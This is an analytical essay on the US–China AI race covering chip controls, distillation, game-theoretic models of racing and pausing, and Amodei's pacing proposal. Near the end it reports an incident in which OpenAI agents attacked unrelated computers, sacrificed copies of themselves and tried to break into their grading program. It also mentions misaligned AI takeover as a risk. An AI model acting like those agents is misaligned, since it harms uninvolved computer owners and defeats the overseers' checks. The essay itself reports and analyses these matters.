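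An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power. The delay in capabilities would probably be shorter, since they could still distil or steal models.

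The rule's effect depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk expects a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028 for every additional tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops. But the rule exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, like those that choose videos for an app, and officials will have to decide how broadly to interpret that exemption. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent chips there.

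Early signs suggest that the controls are hurting Chinese AI labs. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, might slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of six months apart, if it lost all its foreign computing power. Companies that build AI into their products have barely noticed the controls, according to an education-technology founder in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The controls therefore do little to slow the wide adoption that Beijing's plans emphasise.

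### What would happen if the United States slowed down?

The race argument assumes that China would continue at about the same speed and eventually pass a slower United States. ChinaTalk's December analysis tests this assumption against two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the US restricts computing power or research methods, such as using AI to automate AI research. In the second, companies keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it.

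If a limit halved American developers' current computing power, they would lose one doubling, or 3.25 months at IFP's rate. Their models would then improve more slowly, and Chinese developers would have less to copy. A rough extension of IFP's arithmetic shows that the effect of reduced copying depends on how distillation works.

| US advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always closes half the gap |
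|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8-fold (US gives up half) | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4-fold (US gives up three-quarters) | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more realistic than the one before it. A developer learns less from someone else's model as its own approaches the same level, and learns very little once the two are equal. Partly for this reason, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the company's AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* translates a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of Zhang, in which he said distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" Claude. Some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but cannot overtake it.

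ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would lose the US part of its lead, but probably not all of it. The table supports that for a one-time cut of half. A permanent ceiling would be more dangerous, because China would keep adding chips and the ratio would keep falling. A ban on automated research is harder to assess, since how much it would slow the US depends on how much AI speeds up research, and an American ban would not bind anyone in China.

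Longer delays before release work differently because they also delay Chinese developers who build their own versions by querying the American model. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. If it releases the model at once, Chinese developers start querying it that month, and their versions come out in July. If the company first spends six months on testing, the Chinese developers can't start until July, and their versions come out the following January. Customers in both countries wait six months longer, but the American company has spent those months improving its next model in private.

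For this reason ChinaTalk thinks release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. Chinese developers would still make some progress of their own, so the best *public* American model might lose some of its advantage for a while. ChinaTalk also notes that delaying releases differs from pacing because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Delays keep untested models away from the public but give safety researchers no extra time before stronger models exist.

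### Coding, Chinese chips and the limits of copying

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Coding may be the biggest exception, because users need to see the files a model edits and the commands it runs. A Chinese developer can record those steps, run the code to check that it works, and train on the successes. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on this kind of work, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic first reported.

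According to ChinaTalk, coding is where China has gained most from following American models and come closest to matching them. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. The US lead averages seven months, but it may therefore be shorter in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research and for hacking. China's heavy reliance on following American models also means that its coding models might improve noticeably more slowly if American ones stopped improving, but by then they might already be good enough to be dangerous.

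A longer slowdown would also give China time to make better chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to build systems on its processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. China also has a working prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, but it had not yet produced functioning chips when Reuters reported on it, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chip production. On that timescale, a six-month American slowdown would change little, though one lasting several years might change a lot.

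If American companies completely stopped Chinese companies from distilling their models, IFP's figures imply that the American lead could grow to about 13 months, which would give American companies more time to slow down. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less. Some Chinese researchers already doubt the wisdom of relying on distillation, and losing access to American models could push their companies to invest in original methods.

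### How large a lead would be enough?

Even people who accept these estimates often feel that China must have some other advantage. Zilan Qian, who works at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this the "but China" bundle and goes through six common claims.

The first concerns talent. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, but they are exceptions. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

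China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that more power is of little help without chips to use it. Cheap power does let Chinese companies use less efficient chips. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, counts electricity among the reasons a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. But he says the shortage of advanced chipmaking machines is a main obstacle.

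China's surveillance gives its AI developers less of an advantage in data than people often assume. Developers in both countries start with much the same, mostly Western, text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese internet companies have little incentive to share what they hold. The later stages of training, which depend on specialised data, matter more and more. Qian cites an estimate that these stages' share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies specialised data is still young.

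The other three claims are that China leads in commercial products, in the use of freely downloadable models, and in spreading AI through the economy. Qian argues that people who make such claims often mistake ambitions for achievements, and that many of these supposed strengths matter little for progress at the frontier. The commercial claim looks particularly weak, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim about spreading AI is stronger. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says China leads in physical AI, such as robots, and according to Astral Codex Ten, China is most likely to dominate in applications. But an American slowdown at the frontier would not stop American companies from adopting existing models.

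On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say the US should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?", no one had a clear answer. Amodei has written that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down, but that doesn't establish how large a lead would be enough. Qian warns that without a number, people can use "get ahead first" against regulation indefinitely, because fear can grow along with the lead.

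Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to refuse to put a number on how far behind China is. David Sacks said the US was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Suppose that automating research makes progress five times as fast (an invented figure), and that the United States does it seven months before China. By the time China automates its own research, the United States will have made 35 months of progress at the old speed. If a slowdown let China automate research first, China would gain the advantage instead. Anthropic argues for defending the lead now partly because AI increasingly helps to train AI.

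But automated researchers also need computing power. If both countries automated AI research on the same day, the United States, with 16 times as much computing power, could run far more automated researchers and experiments. To pull ahead, China would have to automate AI research well before the United States or greatly reduce the American advantage in chips.

The size of the speed-up is also unknown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but say it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities. If research became only 1.5 times as fast, the seven-month head start in the example would amount to 10.5 months instead of 35.

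## Does racing serve a country's own interest?

Even if China would overtake a slower United States, racing could still be a bad choice for Americans, because a catastrophe that began in an American laboratory would harm them too. The best choice also depends on what China does. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, offers a way to check the claim that a country has to race.

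### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing see AI this way, and illustrate this with the payoffs below. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's. Only the ranking of each country's payoffs matters, not their size.

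| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does:

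| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. But if China holds back, the United States gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. So there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Both countries prefer the one without a race, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

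The two dilemmas differ in whether a country does better by racing alone than by mutual restraint. Making a two-sided race worse is not enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into the other one. If both countries got 1 instead of 2 from racing each other, each would still do better by racing.

A shared risk of catastrophe can turn one dilemma into the other. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that a race by either country, or both, has some chance of causing a catastrophe worth −20 to each (an invented figure). The United States can then expect:

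| Outcome | 2% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| US races alone | 3.52 | 1.6 |
| Both race | 1.56 | −0.2 |
| China races alone | −0.4 | −2 |

At a risk of 2%, racing alone beats mutual restraint, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 10% it is a trust dilemma. The game changes at about 4.2%, where the payoff from racing alone, 4 − 24*p*, equals the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint.

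If China is certain to race, though, the United States should race too at either level of risk, because it is exposed to the danger anyway. It should stay out only if a second racer adds enough danger. For example, if the risk is 10% with one country racing and 20% with two, the United States would get −2.4 by racing and −2 by staying out, so it should stay out.

In some models, the answer follows from the assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security, but only because the definition leaves out the harm from a catastrophe.

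### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which makes it impossible. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

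Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So overtaking pays whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, and the most safety the leader can afford is

**s = Δ / e** (up to a maximum of 1)

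With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Extra teams also increase the danger, because they usually narrow the gap between the best two. The problem is worst when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

*Racing to the Precipice* also concludes that the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. If two teams know they are level, each has to abandon safety completely, because any precaution would let the other win. Teams that don't know their position have less reason to cut safety, since cutting it a little only slightly improves their chance of winning.

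In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that more competitors can mean more danger. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total, they spend more of it on speed, and the danger rises. In the same model, companies in a large enough market race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

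### When would both countries want a moratorium?

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be far worse. They model two countries that each either race towards superintelligence or join a moratorium, a pause in which they make development safe. Four variables determine what the countries do:

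- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one country is ahead, which affects its chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control (*C*) is how bad a catastrophe would be for each country, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is higher when nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible or what it would take.

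If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the winner paused, there is none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Depending on the four variables, the countries end up in one of these situations:

| Situation | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because a catastrophe would cost too much |
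| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, each fearing that the other will win |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival would win if both countries made the same choice, and let *k* = 0.15/σ measure the speed gained by racing. A country whose rival pauses will pause too if

**C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−k)) × q − 1**

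and it will pause even against a racing rival if

**C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(k) − 1) × q − 1**

For two evenly matched countries (*q* = 0.5), the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, even without trust, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
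| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Once *C* passes the lower threshold, a moratorium is in both countries' interest, since neither would gain by leaving it. Between the two thresholds, the countries face a trust dilemma. Above the upper threshold, each would pause whatever the other did.

A clear lead also makes restraint easier. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest, both countries pause once *C* is above about 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Below 1.4, both race.

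Most people would probably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning an AI race is good. If they also accept the 15% figure, the model implies that their country should pause even if its rival races. A government that understands the model and races anyway must doubt the risk or value winning enormously.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump has since revoked that order, so this trend can reverse. Their model also makes a moratorium look unusually attractive, because in it a pause removes all the risk and one of the countries still gets superintelligence eventually.

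### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a paper first posted in December 2025. Two players are about to finish AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The payoffs are:

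**Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D**

The catastrophe harms both players by the same amount, *D*, so *D* cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), regardless of *D*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI is worth 5, deploying it costs 1, the second player gets nothing, there is a 90% chance of safety, and a catastrophe does 100 in harm to each player. The leader's expected payoff is 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and the follower's is −10. Both would rather nobody deployed AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. If a catastrophe did 1,000 in harm instead, the payoffs would be −96.5 and −100, and the leader would still be 3.5 better off than the follower.

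Tan calls the range of AGI values in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from about 1.1, above which a player wants to go first, to 12.2, above which deployment brings an expected gain. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If the loss is ten times as large, the upper limit rises to 112.2 and the lower limit doesn't change.

The problem gets worse if each competitor thinks it is the most careful. If a company believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, going first seems to halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10%. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees this reasoning in Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have all justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes such people more eager to build AGI first.

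Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly because they make different assumptions about what holding back achieves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. If *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of victory. In Tan's basic model, the danger is the same whoever deploys, so a player who waits gives up the prize without making anyone safer.

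Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and that each player expects the other to deploy, so the model leaves out the possibility that the rival would wait too. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which the players choose before the race begins and restraint can be stable. In Tan's own formula for safety, π rises with time spent on research, so both players would be safer if both waited.

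The suicide region therefore describes the last moments of a race better than the years before them. A country whose rival is months behind can wait to deploy without losing immediately. Tan also proposes ways out of the region, such as making developers liable for harm or sharing the prize. If the follower got half the value, neither player would gain by going first.

### What if each side can see the other stop?

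At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why companies with such preferences might fail to stop.

In the model, two companies advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on the more advanced company's technology and doesn't fall as that technology improves. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk.

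A company deciding whether to go further while its rival stands still compares the growth in its profits with the danger of losing them. If another month of work would raise its future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of losing them all (invented figures), the company would do better to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company immediately sees when the other stops, and everyone knows that everyone is rational, no equilibrium goes past the point where the danger first equals the growth in profits. At that point, a company can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

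They also prove that the companies always go at least as far as a monopolist would. Competition may push them further, but not all the way to disaster.

The reassuring result depends on companies noticing quickly when a rival stops. If they take long enough to notice, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If each company thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Rational companies with enough trust in each other will almost certainly stop.

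At intermediate levels of trust, however, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. This can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. Early stopping works again only when detection becomes even faster.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the models differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and make one choice, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond.

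After Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI could. Disaster is possible only when AI gets ahead of safety, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap grows. The companies maximise their own profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

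If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and if the danger is high, only pacing is. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of AI and safety, not on past conduct such as broken promises.

The condition under which both companies would earn more by pacing than by racing is simple. Let *a* be the rate at which each company's profits grow if both advance at full speed, and let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of that full speed. Pacing pays better if the effective hazard, which is the average danger of racing expressed as a constant yearly rate, is at least

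**(1 − g) × a**

If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed (invented figures), pacing is more profitable once the effective hazard reaches 10% a year. If safety research moves at 80% of full speed, the threshold falls to 4%, because pacing then slows growth less.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and companies are more patient about future profits. But even with very fast safety research, each company may still race because it expects the other to. Secret progress makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its best models for months can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Both papers are about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

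### What people do in an experimental race

All these models assume rational players. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population whose members copy the most successful strategies. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and close, unsafe development spreads unless the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). But everyone would be better off developing safely at any risk above the lower threshold of 1 − 1/*s*.

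When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the risk is between about 33% and 78%, people choose the unsafe approach even though safety would be better for the population. Above that range, people choose safety without regulation. Below it, the faster, riskier approach is better for everyone, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave in a similar game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. About 44% were from South Africa. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. After the fifth round,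 the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The game's rules make it possible to work out what players could expect to earn if they made the same choice every round:

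| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, players who stick to one choice face a trust dilemma, in which two safe players do far better than players in any other pairing.

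Participants in every group still chose unsafe development more than half the time: 64.0% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but there was no significant difference. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it significantly more often. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

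The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. If that was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe reply were roughly twice as high. People in a trust dilemma would behave this way if they were willing to be safe but didn't want to be the only one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Falling behind was a barely significant predictor of unsafe choices in one full statistical model (*p* = 0.048) and not a significant one in another (*p* = 0.113). The effect also appeared mainly after both players had chosen safety. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to test them.

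The experiment also provides little evidence about how much competition itself contributes to recklessness, because everybody competed under the same rules and nobody played alone for comparison. Each player's risk fell only on that player, so losing the race was a way to stay safe, whereas in a race to superintelligence the loser might die in a catastrophe caused by the winner.

### The philosophical case against racing

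Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AGI turns the race into a trust dilemma. They grant most of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI may come soon and give its owner overwhelming power, but argue that racing raises several largely independent risks of catastrophe. AI with goals its designers did not intend, called misaligned AI, could take over. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat. Rapid disruption could weaken societies until they collapse, or people could gradually hand over control to machines.

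Technical research on alignment would address only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. The other dangers also require laws, treaties or stronger institutions, which take time to build. A race shortens that time and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If it could locate submarines, as Aschenbrenner expects, the country that owns them might prepare to launch at the first sign of attack. If armies let AI make decisions faster, leaders would have less time to correct a mistake. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side in a crisis could believe it would win a war.

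Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models to study, and that such models can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible. But if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails.

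They also question whether leading the race would let a country dominate its rivals. It may need to be many generations of AI ahead, and rivals could steal its models or attack its data centres before then. If AI started improving itself very quickly, the leader could get that far ahead but would also be more likely to lose control of its AI.

In their payoff tables, the extra dangers lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing alone is then still as good as mutual restraint, so to get a trust dilemma they also raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that countries could cooperate on safety. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is possible, and someone who thinks rivals will cheat has little reason to accept a value of 5.

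Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think that situation is unrealistic, because racing convinces other countries that they must race too, and holding back makes restraint look possible. This is plausible if the rival is still undecided, as China may be about superintelligence, but much less plausible if it has already committed to racing.

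### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that holds back also has ways to stop a rival from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals could secretly sabotage the project, hack it or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and says it is describing how states may behave, not calling for attacks.

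The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In the payoff table for the original prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If sabotage would reduce the racer's payoff to 0, restraint is the better choice when sabotage has more than a 25% chance of succeeding, even before counting the danger of war.

The threat has to be credible, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see reasons to doubt that it is. Countries have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, even during wars. AI developers will also improve their security, perhaps with AI's help. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was inside.

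Deterrence also works only if everyone knows about it and agrees on what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that produces superintelligence may look like any other. Sabotage also cannot stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, which might eventually need so little computing power that there would be no large data centre to attack.

One reply is that even a temporary delay gives people time to work on safety and negotiate. An unrestrained race could also lead to war, so the danger of escalation counts against both racing and deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which is more likely to end in nuclear war. They are much more confident in recommending cooperation than deterrence.

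### From models to governments

Models like these can show that a popular argument is incomplete. Aschenbrenner and others may be right that a country would be foolish to hold back while its rival raced, but that is also true in a trust dilemma. To show that racing is best whatever the rival does, they would also have to show that a country does better by racing while its rival holds back than it does when both hold back.

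Nobody can use the models to determine which dilemma the United States and China are in, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody can measure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives readers sliders to enter their own estimates of the danger. Officials who entered different numbers would get different recommendations from the same model. A government's behaviour also depends on what its leaders believe, and the two governments may not agree. If Washington thinks a catastrophe very unlikely while Beijing thinks it likely, one may see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a trust dilemma.

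Most of the models also simplify the choices. Roussel and colleagues let two countries choose only once, between a full race and a full pause, and suspect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. But a country that could continue with more safety work might sometimes prefer that to racing or pausing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, which at least lets each react to what the other has done.

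The most doubtful simplification may be that a country has a single interest. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians also compete with each other, and that presidential elections come every four years. A president who speeds up AI can take credit for the growth before the next election, while much of the added danger may fall on a successor. Companies also have reasons to go faster that may have nothing to do with their country's safety. So a government might race even if, in every model, its country would be better off holding back.

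## Can companies or governments agree to slow down?

The race argument depends on the assumption that rivals will not slow down together, so anyone who slows down does so alone. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training, the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a plan to slow down, and the United States and China discussed AI safety. So far, companies have shown that they can slow down briefly on their own, but nobody has agreed to a limit on speed that also binds a rival.

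### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to its task. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that agents sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

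The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants them to do: align models better with human values, study what happens inside them, test them for longer and run their operations more carefully.

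Under the plan, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. The evaluators could observe training as well as test finished models, and they would report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies followed.

Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. Finally, democracies would negotiate with China at four levels of ambition. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. He doesn't think these steps have to happen in a strict order.

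Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through tighter chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation. This makes sense if China never agrees to anything, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But it makes agreement harder, since the United States would be asking for restraint from a country whose AI industry it was trying to hold back. The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto).

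Aditya Sinha makes a similar point in his New Indian Express column, using the model by Roussel and colleagues. He places Amodei's plan in their "Subversion" situation, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. He notes that the laggard in the model stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

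In the model, a country that is far behind has to fear a catastrophe more than an evenly matched one does before it will join a pause. A wider lead therefore makes the laggard harder to persuade, although it also makes the laggard less likely to win.

### Who agreed, and to what

Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). After the essay, he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

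Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, though that would not pace the research itself. Hassabis also supported the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of it, and Sinha adds that none of the three named a rate of progress. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the most concrete result.

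Some executives had recently resisted much weaker measures. In August, according to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own company called Trump and stopped a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. A PYMNTS headline that month, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted the two companies' approaches to speed.

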